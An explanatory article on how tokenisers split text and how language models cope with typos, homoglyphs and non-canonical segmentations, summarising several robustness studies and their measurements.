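# Typos, tokenisation and the robustness of language models to character-level noise

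## How text becomes tokens, and what a typo does to them

Tokenisation turns written text into the numbers a language model computes with. A program called the tokeniser splits the text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary, and the model receives one number per token. Most current models use subword tokens, which can be whole words, parts of words or single characters. The tokeniser usually keeps a common word as one token and splits a rare word into several.

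Robustness to character-level noise is how well a model keeps its accuracy when a few letters of its input are wrong, missing, added or out of order. Such errors are common because people mistype and scanning software misreads. A person reading "doctro" in a sentence about a hospital will barely slow down. For a model with subword tokens, the same typo can replace the single token for "doctor" with two or three tokens that have little to do with medicine. Experiments do not all agree on whether this does much harm to the model's answers, or on the separate question of whether the tokeniser is to blame when it does.

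### Characters and bytes

Computers store text as numbers. The Unicode standard gives every character its own number, called a code point. The Latin letter "a" is 97, while the identical-looking Cyrillic letter is 1072. *Between words and characters* (Mielke, Alyafeai and colleagues, 2021), a survey of tokenisation, counts 143,859 code points in version 13.0 of the standard, most of which will never appear in a model's training data.

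UTF-8, the encoding used by about 99% of web pages, writes each code point as one to four bytes, which are numbers from 0 to 255. Unaccented Latin letters, digits and ordinary punctuation take one byte each, the Cyrillic "а" takes two (208 and 176), and most Chinese characters take three. A byte-level model uses these bytes as its input units, so it needs no learned vocabulary. Mielke and colleagues object to calling such models "token-free". They argue that bytes are also a tokenisation, fixed in advance by a standards body, and that it makes text in most non-Latin scripts much longer than Latin text with the same content.

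### The vocabulary and the embedding table

A vocabulary is a list of strings, each with an ID from 0 upwards. The model has an embedding table with one row of numbers, a vector, for each ID, and training sets the values in these rows. The model looks up the row for each token in the input and from then on computes only with the vectors.

Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2026) give the example of "dogs" in *TokSuite*. If the tokeniser splits it into "dog" and "s", the model can reuse what it has learned about "dog", but it has to combine the two pieces. If "dogs" is a single token, its vector already includes the plural, but nothing in its ID links it to "dog". Similarly, two tokens that share five letters have separate rows in the embedding table, so the model can learn about their letters only through training. Models do learn some spelling this way. Mielke and colleagues cite Itzhak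 and Levy, who recovered spellings from trained subword models.

A large vocabulary can take up most of a model's parameters. In mT5-Base, a multilingual model from Google, the vocabulary tables hold 256 million parameters, about 66% of the model, according to *ByT5* (Xue, Barua and colleagues, 2021). The paper's byte-level model, also called ByT5, needs only 256 rows for the bytes and three for special purposes. Its sequences are longer, though, because one mT5 token covers 4.1 bytes on average.

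### Three ways to build a vocabulary

Byte-pair encoding (BPE) began as a method of data compression. Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015), in *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units*, adapted it to split words for translation systems. Training starts from single characters plus a marker for the end of a word, "·". The algorithm counts every pair of neighbouring symbols in the training text, joins the most frequent pair into a new symbol wherever it occurs, and repeats both steps until the vocabulary reaches the desired size.

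Their toy dictionary has four words: low, lowest, newer and wider. Suppose that each occurs once. Five pairs then tie at two occurrences (l-o, o-w, w-e, e-r and r-·), so the order is partly arbitrary. The published run goes:

1. r and · become r· (in newer and wider)
2. l and o become lo (in low and lowest)
3. lo and w become low (in low and lowest)
4. e and r· become er· (in newer and wider)

After these four merges, no pair occurs more than once. The vocabulary contains the eleven starting symbols and the four new ones. The tokeniser splits a new word into characters, then applies the merges in the same order. The word "lower", which is not in the dictionary, becomes low + er·.

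A typo changes which merges apply. "Lowre" becomes low + r + e + ·, because the "r" is no longer at the end of the word and merges 1 and 4 cannot apply. "Lwoer" becomes l + w + o + er·. Each swap of neighbouring letters doubles the number of tokens.

Applying the merges to a string always gives the same result, so the tokeniser normally produces one token sequence for it, called its canonical segmentation. Other sequences can spell the same text. *Subword Regularization* (Kudo, 2018) lists five ways to split "Hello world" with a single vocabulary. The model receives Hell + o + world as the token IDs 13586, 137, 255, and H + ello + world as 320, 7363, 255.

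WordPiece, the algorithm behind Google's BERT models, also builds its vocabulary up from characters. It merges the pair that most improves the fit of a simple language model to the training text, whereas BPE merges the most frequent pair. It also splits new words differently, taking the longest vocabulary entry that matches the start of the word, then the longest that matches the start of the remainder, and so on to the end (Song, Salcianu and colleagues, 2020, *Fast WordPiece Tokenization*).

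Unigram, which Kudo introduced, starts with a vocabulary that is far too large and shrinks it. Each piece has a probability, and the probability of a segmentation is the product of its pieces' probabilities. The tokeniser chooses the most probable segmentation. In training, the algorithm estimates the pieces' probabilities, calculates how much worse the model would fit the text without each piece, drops the least useful pieces (the bottom fifth each round, in Kudo's example) and repeats. It always keeps single characters. Many models use BPE or Unigram through SentencePiece, a software package that offers both.

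### Before the algorithm starts

Most tokenisers prepare the text first, and some typos do their damage at this stage.

Pre-tokenisation splits the text into rough chunks, usually words, and no token can cross a boundary between chunks. According to Altıntaş and colleagues, the rules of OpenAI's GPT-2 split text at spaces and wherever letters, digits and punctuation meet. This means "New York" can never be one token, and neither can "d0ctor" with a zero in it, which the rules split into d, 0 and ctor before any merges. GPT-4's rules also split long numbers into groups of three digits. If a typo removes the first digit of 1234567, the groups change from 123, 456, 7 to 234, 567, with no group in common.

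Byte fallback puts all 256 byte values into the vocabulary, so that the tokeniser can spell out any character for which it has no token. Without it, the tokeniser may replace such a character with a generic "unknown" token, and the model can't tell what the character was. The multilingual version of BERT, mBERT, has no byte fallback. Its tokeniser turns the correct Turkish word "ineğin" ("of the cow") into one unknown token, but splits the misspelling "inekin" into two ordinary tokens.

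Unicode normalisation gives a consistent encoding to characters that can be encoded in more than one way. An "é" can be a single code point, or an "e" followed by a separate accent. NFC joins the two parts and NFD separates them. NFKC joins them and also replaces stylistic variants, such as full-width or superscript characters, with plain ones. That helps with decorated text, but it is irreversible because m² and m2 become the same string. None of the three turns a Cyrillic "а" into a Latin "a". Ten of the fourteen tokenisers in *TokSuite* do no normalisation.

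### "Doctor" and "doctro"

Altıntaş and colleagues list how several tokenisers split "doctor" and the typo "doctro". They seem to have entered the two words as one string, which would put a space before only the typo. In the table, ␣ marks that space where they print it, and ## marks a WordPiece token that continues a word.

| Tokeniser | Vocabulary size | "doctor" | "doctro" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (OpenAI) | 50,257 | doctor | doct + ro |
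| Comma (Common Pile project) | 64,000 | do + ctor | ␣doc + tro |
| mBERT (Google) | 110,000 | doctor | doc + ##tro |
| Llama-3.2 (Meta) | 128,256 | doctor | ␣do + ct + ro |
| Tekken (Mistral) | 130,000 | doctor | doct + ro |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 200,000 | doctor | doct + ro |
| Aya (Cohere) | 255,029 | doctor | ␣doct + ro |
| ByT5 (Google) | 259 | d + o + c + t + o + r | d + o + c + t + r + o |

Six of the eight have a single token for the clean word. Comma might too if the word had a space in front of it, because many tokenisers store "hello" with and without a leading space as different tokens. Training has adjusted that token's vector in every sentence where the token appeared, so the vector carries what the model has learned about doctors. The swap replaces the token with "Doct" and "ro", whose vectors were learned from other words that contain them. These two pieces rarely appear side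 by side in training text except where someone made the same typo, so the model has to infer the meaning from an unfamiliar combination and the rest of the sentence.

A larger vocabulary does not help here. Aya's is five times the size of GPT-2's, but the split is the same. A typo can avoid being split if it is common enough to have its own token, and Altıntaş and colleagues point out that a tokeniser trained on raw web text is more likely to have one for "teh".

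In UTF-8, the clean word is 100, 111, 99, 116, 111, 114 and the typo is 100, 111, 99, 116, 114, 111, with the last two bytes swapped. The token-edit distance (the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one token sequence into the other) is two for both bytes and GPT-2's tokens. However, the typo leaves four of the six bytes in place but nothing of GPT-2's original sequence.

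This argument is about the input, so it doesn't establish how well a byte-level model will answer. Such a model has to build "doctor" from six uninformative bytes even when the spelling is right, and the byte string "doctro" is as rare in training text as the token pair.

### Kinds of noise

A character-level perturbation changes individual characters but leaves the text readable to a person. The table shows the usual kinds, applied to the phrase "a doctor".

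| Perturbation | Cause | Result | Effect on the bytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyboard slip | A finger lands on a neighbouring key | a doctir | Replaces one |
| Deletion | A key fails to register | a docor | Removes one |
| Insertion | A key registers twice | a docttor | Adds one |
| Swap | Two keys in the wrong order | a doctro | Exchanges two |
| Scan error | Software misreads a shape | a d0ctor | Replaces one |
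| Homoglyph | Copying between scripts, or deceit | a dоctor (Cyrillic "о") | Replaces one with two |
| Removed space | A missed space bar | adoctor | Removes one |

Homoglyphs are characters that look alike but have different codes. Unlike the other cases in the list, swapping one for another produces an error that a person can't see.

Experiments also differ in their noise rate, the share of characters or words they corrupt, and the two measures are easy to confuse. If a test corrupts each character with a probability of 5%, a six-letter word stays intact with probability 0.95⁶, or about 74%. So 5% noise per character damages about a quarter of six-letter words, compared with 5% of them when the rate is per word.

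Whether errors are random or chosen by an attacker matters even more. A test with random errors measures average damage, while an adversarial test searches for the edit that does the most harm. "Doctor" has five pairs of neighbouring letters to swap. Suppose that each swap, independently, has a 10% chance of making the model answer wrongly. A random swap does harm 10% of the time, but an attacker who may try all five on the same model finds a harmful one 41% of the time (1 − 0.9⁵). Some attacks target the tokeniser. Altıntaş and colleagues cite Wang and colleagues, who degraded strong models with "trap words", made by joining two vocabulary tokens so that together they spell a different token. Such results show what a hostile user could achieve, but they are a poor guide to how much harm ordinary typing errors do.

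### Measuring the damage

The starting point is clean accuracy, the share of correct answers on unperturbed text. The absolute drop is clean accuracy minus accuracy on the perturbed text, in percentage points. The relative accuracy drop divides that by the clean accuracy:

relative accuracy drop = (clean accuracy − perturbed accuracy) / clean accuracy

A lower relative drop means a more robust model. If a model's accuracy falls from 90% to 72%, its absolute drop is 18 points and its relative drop is 18/90, or 0.20. The relative drop is negative when a model does better on the noisy text. Studies of translation use BLEU instead of accuracy. BLEU is a score from 0 to 100 that measures how many short word sequences a translation shares with a reference translation.

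Both measures make weak models look more robust than they are, so a robustness score means little without the clean accuracy beside it. If a second model falls from 30% to 27% on the same questions, its absolute drop is 3 points and its relative drop is 0.10. That relative drop is half the first model's, so the second model appears twice as robust. But if each question has four options, guessing alone gives 25%. The second model's lead over guessing fell from 5 points to 2, a loss of 60%, while the first model's fell from 65 points to 47, a loss of 28%. Real comparisons are rarely so lopsided, but the same concern applies to *TokSuite*, where TokenMonster has the smallest average relative drop of any tokeniser and also the lowest clean accuracy, 76% against 88% for the best.

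### Four possible culprits

When a model does worse on noisy text, the tokeniser is an obvious possible cause. Xue and colleagues argue that a typo can completely change a word's tokens and so lead to wrong predictions. If they are right, noise should affect two models differently even if they differ only in their tokeniser, and it should affect byte-level models less. The evidence was mixed from early on. According to Mielke and colleagues, a survey by Libovický and colleagues found character-level translation systems no more robust to text from new domains than other systems, and Rosales Núñez and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about noisy text written by internet users.

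Training data could matter as much. A model trained often enough on "doct" and "ro" together may learn what they mean, without any change to the tokeniser. Another option is to vary the segmentation during training. Kudo trained translation models on randomly sampled segmentations of each sentence and reported better results, especially on text unlike the training data. Chai, Fang and colleagues (2024) likewise found in *Tokenization Falling Short* that BPE-dropout, which skips some merges at random, reduces the harm from typos. Training data also complicates comparisons between byte-level and subword models. If both train on the same number of input units, the byte-level model sees only about a quarter as much text.

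The sources disagree most openly about whether model size explains robustness. Chai and colleagues conclude that adding parameters reduces the problem but does not remove it. Altıntaş and colleagues trained models of 300 million, 1 billion and 7 billion parameters with one tokeniser and found little difference in robustness, except under noise such as typos. Because of that exception, the two findings may disagree less than they seem to.

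Finally, the typo may have destroyed information that no model could recover. Removing one character can turn "10% of 100" into "1% of 100", a well-formed question with a different answer. In milder cases, the context still shows what the writer meant. When Altıntaş and colleagues changed "week" to "weak" in a question about the number of days in a week, six of their fourteen models answered incorrectly, although both words are ordinary tokens and the change didn't split the word into smaller pieces. A person would have guessed the intended word, so the sentence still contained the information. If lost information were the main cause of the drop, people, byte-level models and models that read text as an image would all do as badly on noisy text as subword models.

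## Measuring what one wrong character does to the token sequence

*When Is Noise Response Universal?* (Tao, Friedland and Kong, Amazon, 2026) measures how typos change the tokenisation of whole texts and tests whether that change explains how models respond to noise. It compares nine embedding models, which turn a sentence into a single vector, with 18 decoder-only models, the kind behind chatbots.

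A wrong letter changes how the tokeniser splits the word, and the new split depends on the tokeniser's vocabulary. A missing word leaves the other tokens unchanged. Wrong letters should therefore disturb the token sequence more than missing words, and their effect should vary between models with different tokenisers.

### Token-edit distance

To compare texts of different lengths, Tao and colleagues divide the token-edit distance by the number of tokens in the clean text. If each word in "the doctor is in" is one token, deleting "doctor" takes one edit, which gives 1/4. Replacing "doctor" with the two tokens "doct" and "ro" takes a substitution and an insertion, which gives 2/4.

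The main test uses two kinds of noise. Character noise replaces each character with a random one with probability ε, and word dropout removes each word with probability ε. The table gives the normalised distance on English text at ε = 0.1.

| Tokeniser | Words dropped | Characters replaced | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| WordPiece (MiniLM, BGE) | 0.09 | 0.72 | 7.8 |
| SentencePiece (GTR-T5) | 0.09 | 0.86 | 9.8 |
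| BPE (GPT-2) | 0.11 | 0.71 | 6.8 |
| BPE (Qwen2.5) | 0.11 | 0.66 | 6.2 |
| BPE (Llama) | 0.11 | 0.69 | 6.6 |

Each wrong character changed 2.7 to 3.7 tokens on average, and each missing word changed 1.0 to 1.7. The ratio in the last column falls towards 4 at higher noise rates. The figures may differ for other scripts. For example, a visible Korean character is a block of several letters, so a typo can change only part of it. *Quantifying and Mitigating Korean Jamo-Level Typographical Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2026) examines such typos.

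Token-edit distance is a finer measure than the change in input length that *Beyond Clean Accuracy* (2026) uses, because length stays the same when a typo swaps one token for another. But it doesn't account for what the tokens mean, so two misspellings with the same token-edit distance can do different amounts of harm. *Can Pretrained Language Models Derive Correct Semantics from Corrupt Subwords under Noise?* (Li, Liu and Gao, 2023) compared BERT's vectors for correct and misspelled words by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way. The average similarity was 0.29 when the noise broke up a word that had been a single token, as when "tasty" becomes "taaasty". It was 0.58 when some of the original tokens survived and 0.69 when all of them did, with extra ones added. The similarity between a correct word and the unrelated word "the" was also 0.69. Extra tokens lowered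 the similarity more in the middle of a word (0.59) than at the end (0.70).

### Measuring the response

Developers train embedding models to give similar vectors to sentences with similar meanings. Tao and colleagues tested theirs mainly on STS-B, a set of sentence pairs that people have rated for similarity. The score, ρ, is the rank correlation between the model's similarities and the human ratings. They measured it at 13 noise rates from 0 to 50%, divided by the clean score and fitted a curve:

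ρ(ε)/ρ(0) = A·e^(−kε) + (1 − A)

A is the share of the score that noise can remove, and k is how fast that share is lost as noise increases. A was about 1 in all nine models, so only k needs comparing. For dropped words, k was between 1.41 and 1.57. A k of 1.5 predicts that a model keeps 86% of its clean score at a 10% noise rate, and the measured values were 87–89%. For replaced characters, k was between 5.68 and 8.70. The fit is looser for these, since a k of 8.70 predicts 42% of the clean score at a 10% noise rate, but no model fell below 51%.

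A decoder-only model produces a probability for every possible next token. Tao and colleagues compared the probabilities after a clean sentence, P, with those after its noisy version, Q, using the Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence:

JS(P, Q) = ½ Σ P log(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log(Q/M), where M = (P + Q)/2

The JS divergence between P and Q is 0 when they are identical and log 2, about 0.69, when they have no token in common. Suppose only two next words are possible, and noise changes their probabilities from 90% and 10% to 60% and 40%. The JS divergence is then 0.06, and the model's first choice stays the same. With 10% character noise, the average divergence for each of the 18 models ranged from 0.24 to 0.36. These figures measure how far the predictions moved, not how much worse the answers became.

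Tao and colleagues measured how much the models differ from one another using the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation across models divided by their mean, and averaged it over the noise rates. For the decoder-only models, they applied it to 1 − JS.

| Models | Words dropped | Characters replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding (9) | 2.2% | 14.2% |
| Decoder-only (18) | 2.0% | 4.8% |

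The result for decoder-only models depends on the measure used. JS can't exceed 0.69, so 1 − JS can't fall below 0.31, which brings the curves closer together. Dividing each model's JS by the level at which it flattens out changes the two figures to 5.7% and 7.0%, which keeps their order but makes the gap much smaller.

### How much the tokeniser explains

If tokenisers cause the spread under character noise, models with the same tokeniser should respond alike, and to some extent they do. The spread is 14.2% across all nine embedding models, but roughly half that among models that share a tokeniser (5.6% for MiniLM's and 8.6% for BERT's). However, such models often have more than a tokeniser in common. Two of the nine are the 6-layer and 12-layer versions of all-MiniLM, so it is unsurprising that their decay rates are almost the same (8.38 and 8.34).

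Some of the study's other results don't fit the explanation well. SentencePiece had the largest token-edit distance in the table, yet GTR-T5, the embedding model that uses it, was the most robust of the nine (k = 5.68). The seven Qwen2.5 models share a tokeniser, but their JS divergences at 10% character noise range from 0.27 to 0.36, which covers most of the spread across all 18 models.

Training can make a bigger difference than any of this. BERT-large has a k of 24.21 under character noise. The embedding model e5-large-v2 has the same architecture and tokeniser, but its developers also trained it to compare sentences, and its k is 7.21. To test the effect of such training, Tao and colleagues gave eight models with different designs the same contrastive training, which pulls the vectors of matching sentences together and pushes others apart. The spread between the models fell from 14.3%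 to 2.8% under dropped words, but only from 29.7% to 13.0% under character noise. The tokeniser is a likely cause of the differences that remained there.

In another experiment, Tao and colleagues kept the share of corrupted characters fixed but grouped them into contiguous blocks. With single characters, the normalised token-edit distance was 0.73 and the spread between the embedding models was 14.3%. With blocks of 12 characters, these fell to 0.36 and 5.6%. They take this as evidence that disturbance to the token sequence controls the spread. But longer blocks also hit fewer words, which could itself reduce the spread, and the same problem affects the comparison between character noise and dropped words.

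### Counting the damaged words

At a 10% rate, word dropout removes 10% of words. Character noise applies the rate to each character, so it damages 41% of five-letter words (1 − 0.9⁵), about four times as many. Dividing the ratios in the first table by 4.1 gives 1.5 to 2.4. By this estimate, a damaged word changes the token sequence more than a missing one, but most of the six- to tenfold gap comes from damaging more words.

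The same arithmetic weakens the block experiment. If the overall rate was 10%, blocks of 12 characters would touch only about 13% of five-letter words, compared with 41% for single characters. The number of damaged words would fall by two-thirds while the token-edit distance only halved, so each damaged word must have changed more tokens than before. The models became more alike, but this could be because fewer words were damaged.

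If a misspelled word did as much harm as a missing one, 10% character noise would be as harmful as dropping 41% of words, and with k = 1.5 the embedding models would keep 54% of their clean score. They actually kept 51–63%, so a misspelled word was little more useful to them than a missing one. This is a poor result, because a person can usually read the misspelling. The tokeniser may well be the reason these models can't.

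It also fits a caveat from Tao and colleagues, who found that at equal token-edit distance, a word edit displaces the sentence's representation about three times more than a character edit. A misspelling changes more tokens than a deletion, but each changed token shifts the representation less. Tao and colleagues therefore call token-edit distance a strong mediator rather than a full explanation.

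Other studies disagree on whether character-level or word-level errors are worse. Garg and Beck (2026), in *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, tested five chat models of 1 to 32 billion parameters with both kinds at the same rate. Shuffling the letters inside words reduced accuracy less than deleting the words. In contrast, *Small Data, Big Noise* (2026) reports that most word-level edits left a sentence's embedding close to those of clean sentences, while many character-level edits moved it well outside that region. The chat models may have been better at using context, or the tasks may have been less sensitive to errors.

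The spread between models is more reliable than the ratio. Dropping 30% of words and replacing 10% of characters affect roughly similar numbers of words and do roughly similar damage. The nine embedding models kept between 63% and 65% of their clean score with words dropped, and between 51% and 63% with characters replaced. The models seem to differ more in how they handle misspelled words than missing ones, even when the damage is similar.

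### CANINE, a model without subword tokens

If character noise lowers scores by changing how words are split into tokens, it should lower them less for a model that reads single characters. To test this, Tao and colleagues gave CANINE, a character-level model, the same contrastive training as three subword models (BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT). At 10% character noise, CANINE kept 70% of its clean score, while the subword models kept 49–55%. At 10% word dropout, all four models kept 85–90%.

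The result supports the explanation, but only for part of the loss. CANINE, which has no subword tokeniser, lost 30% of its score, while the subword models lost 47% on average. Even if the tokeniser caused the entire difference, it would account for only 17 of the 47 points, a little over a third of the loss.

It might not be responsible for all 17, because CANINE differs from the other three in several ways that could affect robustness. *CANINE* (Clark, Garrette and colleagues, 2021) describes a model that uses eight hash functions to convert each character's code point into row numbers in eight small tables, then joins the eight rows into one vector. A first layer mixes information between nearby characters. The model then merges every four positions into one, so its main stack of 12 layers processes about as many positions as a subword model would. Google trained CANINE on Wikipedia in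 104 languages, whereas BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT were trained mostly on English.

In Clark and colleagues' experiments on clean text, the effect of replacing subword tokens with characters depended on the rest of the model's design. They retrained mBERT on the same data for a fair comparison, and it scored 63.2 at finding the passage that answers a question. When they only replaced its subword tokens with characters, the score dropped to 59.5 and training became about ten times slower. The full CANINE scored 65.7 or 66.0, depending on how they trained it. But at recognising names in news text, the CANINE version that had scored 65.7 got 74.0 and mBERT got 87.8, apparently because whole-word tokens make names easier to memorise.

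The type of noise may also have helped CANINE, because the test only replaced characters, which leaves all the others in place. Inserting or deleting a character shifts every character after it, so the model merges different groups of four from that point on. The 70% is also a share of CANINE's own clean score, so it can't be used to judge which model is best on noisy text.

Results from one model of this kind can show that reading characters is compatible with greater robustness but doesn't remove the problem. They can't show that the input units made the difference, which would require comparing two models that differ only in those units. *CharacterBERT* (2020) provides a second example, a model that builds one vector per word from its characters, but its comparison with BERT doesn't isolate the input units either. On a test of reasoning about medical text, CharacterBERT was less than 1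 point ahead of BERT on clean input and about 5 points ahead when 40% of the words had a typo.

### From the input to the output

Token-edit distance measures only the change to the input, and a model's many layers may compensate for that change. *How Perturbations Propagate* (Chan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) followed six perturbations through four sizes of GPT-2 and two small Qwen2.5 models, using 300 passages from WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles.

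They measured the output in two ways. Output divergence is the edit distance between the texts the model generates from clean and noisy input, divided by the length of the longer text. Negative log-likelihood (NLL) is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gives the actual next token. The smallest GPT-2 has an NLL of 3.92 on clean text, equivalent to a probability of about 1 in 50. The table shows its results with noise.

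| Perturbation | Divergence, 5% noise | Divergence, 30% noise | NLL, 5% noise | NLL, 30% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random characters | 0.54 | 0.88 | 6.10 | 7.21 |
| Keyboard typos | 0.51 | 0.80 | 5.91 | 7.19 |
| Random tokens | 0.18 | 0.58 | 4.81 | 8.57 |
| Random words | 0.21 | 0.57 | 4.67 | 7.38 |
| Synonyms | 0.13 | 0.42 | 4.21 | 5.43 |
| Shuffled tokens | 0.11 | 0.39 | 4.37 | 6.02 |

Character errors look by far the worst at a 5% rate, but here too, much of the gap comes from the number of words affected. The rate is again per character, so 5% damages about 23% of five-letter words. The change in the generated text (0.54) is close to the change from replacing 30% of whole words (0.57).

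The two measures also rank the perturbations differently. At 30%, random characters change the generated text most, but random tokens raise the NLL more. At 50%, the NLL for random characters falls from 7.21 to 6.73, probably because badly garbled text breaks into many very short tokens, which are easier to predict than whole words.

Random errors are also milder than deliberate ones. Chan and colleagues compared random tokens with HotFlip, an attack that searches for the replacement token that raises the NLL most, at the same positions. HotFlip did more damage in all six models. At a 5% rate, the smallest GPT-2 had an NLL of 5.38 with HotFlip and 4.81 with random tokens.

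### Inside the model

Each layer of a model produces a vector, or hidden state, for every token. Chan and colleagues compared the clean and noisy hidden states with centred kernel alignment (CKA). If a and ã are tables of the two sets of vectors, with the average subtracted from each column, then:

CKA = ‖aᵀã‖² / (‖aᵀa‖ · ‖ãᵀã‖)

The result is 1 when the two sets differ only in rotation and scale, and lower otherwise. It was lowest for random characters and keyboard typos, and stayed fairly high when the researchers shuffled tokens. They also estimated how many dimensions the hidden states occupy. At higher noise rates, character errors reduced this number in GPT-2's early layers, while random tokens increased it more than any other perturbation did.

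The CKA result is hard to interpret because typos change the number of tokens. Chan and colleagues cut every sequence to 128 tokens so that the tables would have the same size. But after a typo that adds a token, position 50 in one table no longer holds the same word as position 50 in the other. They point out that a low score could mean that the typo changed the representation, that the positions don't match, or both.

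They also examined GPT-2's 144 attention heads, the components that set how much information each token takes from earlier ones. Some of these are induction heads, which respond to a repeated sequence of tokens by attending to the token that followed it last time. The more strongly a head behaved this way, the more noise tended to spread out its attention (the correlation was 0.31 with typos and 0.61 with shuffled tokens). To see which heads mattered for the output, they replaced one head's noisy output with its clean output and measured how much the model recovered. Recovery was greatest for heads that make the token they attend to a more likely output. This method also needs matching positions, so it covers only random tokens and shuffling, not typos.

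Garg and Beck did a similar experiment that includes misspellings, restricted to cases where the clean and noisy tokens line up. They replaced hidden states at chosen positions with those from the clean input and measured the effect on the correct answer. In early layers, the positions of the damaged words mattered most. In later layers, the effect moved to the undamaged words around them and finally to the position where the model produces its answer. By then, replacing the states at the damaged positions made little difference. A simple classifier could already predict failure fairly well from the hidden state after the first block of layers, ranking a failing input above a successful one 78% of the time. Models also seem to repair some of the damage as the input passes through their layers. *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness* (2026)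 reports that, in models that receive text one character at a time, the hidden states come to encode the tokens of the original words.

None of this separates the effect of the wrong letter from the effect of the extra tokens. Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues (2025) controlled for this in *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors*. They asked models for the word that fits a definition, such as "cygnet" for "a young swan", and kept only definitions that the model answered correctly. They then inserted a letter, turning "young" into "youneg", which the tokeniser splits into "you" and "neg". The control was the correct spelling split into the same number of tokens, "y" and "oung". They looked for neurons, single units within a layer, that were more active for the typo than for either the clean word or the control.

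Such neurons exist in all ten models they tested, from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families. Many are in the middle layers, with others concentrated in the early layers of Gemma 2 and the late layers of the other two families. So a typo affects more than the number of tokens. But these neurons also matter for clean text. When the researchers switched off the top 0.5% in the smallest Gemma 2, accuracy fell from 86% to 73% with one typo and from 100% to 84% on clean text. Switching off the same number of random neurons had almost no effect on either. Tsuji and colleagues add that their method can't distinguish neurons that help to repair a typo from neurons whose activity the typo has disrupted.

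## The same characters cut into different tokens

A misspelling can change both a word's letters and how it is split into tokens, so a drop in accuracy on misspelled text could come from either. Retokenisation keeps the same characters but splits them into a different valid token sequence, such as "do" and "ctor" instead of "doctor". Any change in the model's answers must then come from the token boundaries. Tsuji and colleagues retokenised a few words in each prompt as a control, and other researchers have retokenised whole prompts.

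Models can receive unusual segmentations outside experiments too. Ghosh and Jyothi (2026) point out in *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* that developers sometimes prune or replace a tokeniser after training, which changes the tokens the model receives for the same text. Unusual segmentations can also weaken a model's safety training and the filters around it.

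### Counting the segmentations of one word

Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Broken Tokens?*, give the example of "cat" with a space in front of it. Its four characters leave three places for a cut, so there are at most 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 segmentations (␣ marks the space):

- no cuts: ␣cat
- one cut: ␣ca + t, ␣c + at, ␣ + cat
- two cuts: ␣c + a + t, ␣ + ca + t, ␣ + c + at
- three cuts: ␣ + c + a + t

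All eight segmentations are valid only if the vocabulary contains every piece. Without a token for ␣ca, seven remain. A string of n characters has at most 2ⁿ⁻¹ segmentations, so "doctor" with its space has at most 64. These counts multiply across words, so ten words of that length have up to 64¹⁰, or about 10¹⁸.

To pick a segmentation at random, Zheng and colleagues' algorithm first counts the ways to segment the rest of the word from each position. It then chooses each piece with probability proportional to the number of ways to segment what follows. Four of the eight segmentations of ␣cat begin with a bare space, so the algorithm starts that way half the time, and each full segmentation has a probability of 1/8. If it chose equally among the four possible first pieces, it would leave the word uncut a quarter of the time.

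A tokeniser's vocabulary can severely limit the number of ways to segment a text. Ghosh and Jyothi report that an average Gujarati sentence has around 10⁶⁰ valid segmentations with the tokeniser of Google's Gemma 3, but about 13 with Qwen3's, because Qwen3's tokeniser already cuts Gujarati almost into single characters.

### Splitting the whole prompt

Zheng and colleagues tested three instruction-tuned models, which have been trained further to follow instructions. Eleven of the 20 benchmarks are multiple-choice tests on subjects such as school science and common sense, and the other nine ask for written answers to questions such as trivia and maths problems. Each model received the prompts with their canonical segmentation, with a random one, and with each character as a separate token. The table shows the share of its score with canonical segmentation that each model kept, averaged over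 the benchmarks, which is 1 minus the relative accuracy drop.

| Model | Random segmentation | Single characters |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 87.7% | 79.4% |
| OLMo-2-7B-Instruct | 73.1% | 62.0% |

Qwen's result is remarkable because none of the models had trained on text tokenised this way. OLMo-2, from the Allen Institute for AI, did much worse, and the averages overstate how well it held up because they don't correct for guessing. On ARC-Easy, a set of science questions with four options, its accuracy fell from 85.4% to 36.4% when the text was split into single characters. It kept 43% of its score but only 19% of its lead over the 25% expected from guessing. Qwen kept 95% of its lead on the same questions.

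Other benchmarks provide little evidence for or against robustness. On Winogrande, which has two options per question, Qwen scored 46.0% with canonical tokens and 43.0% with single characters. That counts as keeping 93% of its performance, but both scores are below the 50% expected from guessing. Qwen's one clear failure was on Winograd, a similar test of what a pronoun refers to, where its score fell from 72.4% to 45.8%.

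Zheng and colleagues varied how finely the text was split by skipping some of the tokeniser's merges, and performance generally fell as the number of tokens increased.

A different segmentation can also help. Llama's tokeniser groups digits from the left, so 1000000 becomes 100 + 000 + 0. When Zheng and colleagues grouped them from the right, as 1 + 000 + 000, the model's accuracy at adding and subtracting ten-digit numbers rose from 36.5% to 70.2%. Splitting text into single characters raised its accuracy at counting letters from 66.5% to 73.5%. But it lowered the model's score on CUTE, a benchmark that includes other character manipulation tasks, from 68.0% to 52.7%, so direct access to the letters doesn't reliably improve spelling skills.

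### Why base models produce garbled text

A base model has only been pre-trained to continue text. Developers usually begin turning it into an assistant with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains it on example instructions and responses. Zheng and colleagues gave models from successive stages of this process general instructions split into single-character tokens. They then measured the share of output words that are among the 10,000 most common in English.

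The base models scored 0.317 at best. One answered a request for a recipe with "I aam glade tio hear", which is garbled but relevant. After SFT, the models wrote mostly normal English, and later training stages added less.

To find which part of SFT makes the difference, the researchers fine-tuned a base model, Llama-3.2-1B, changing one part of the procedure at a time. Ordinary SFT gave a spelling score of 0.786. The model still performed well when it also learned to predict the instructions, as in pre-training, and when plain "Question" and "Answer" labels replaced the usual chat format. The score fell to 0.070 when nothing separated the instruction from the response, and to 0.181 when the chat format was kept but filled with a single response cut in two. The model needed examples in which one party asks and another answers, with a marker between the two.

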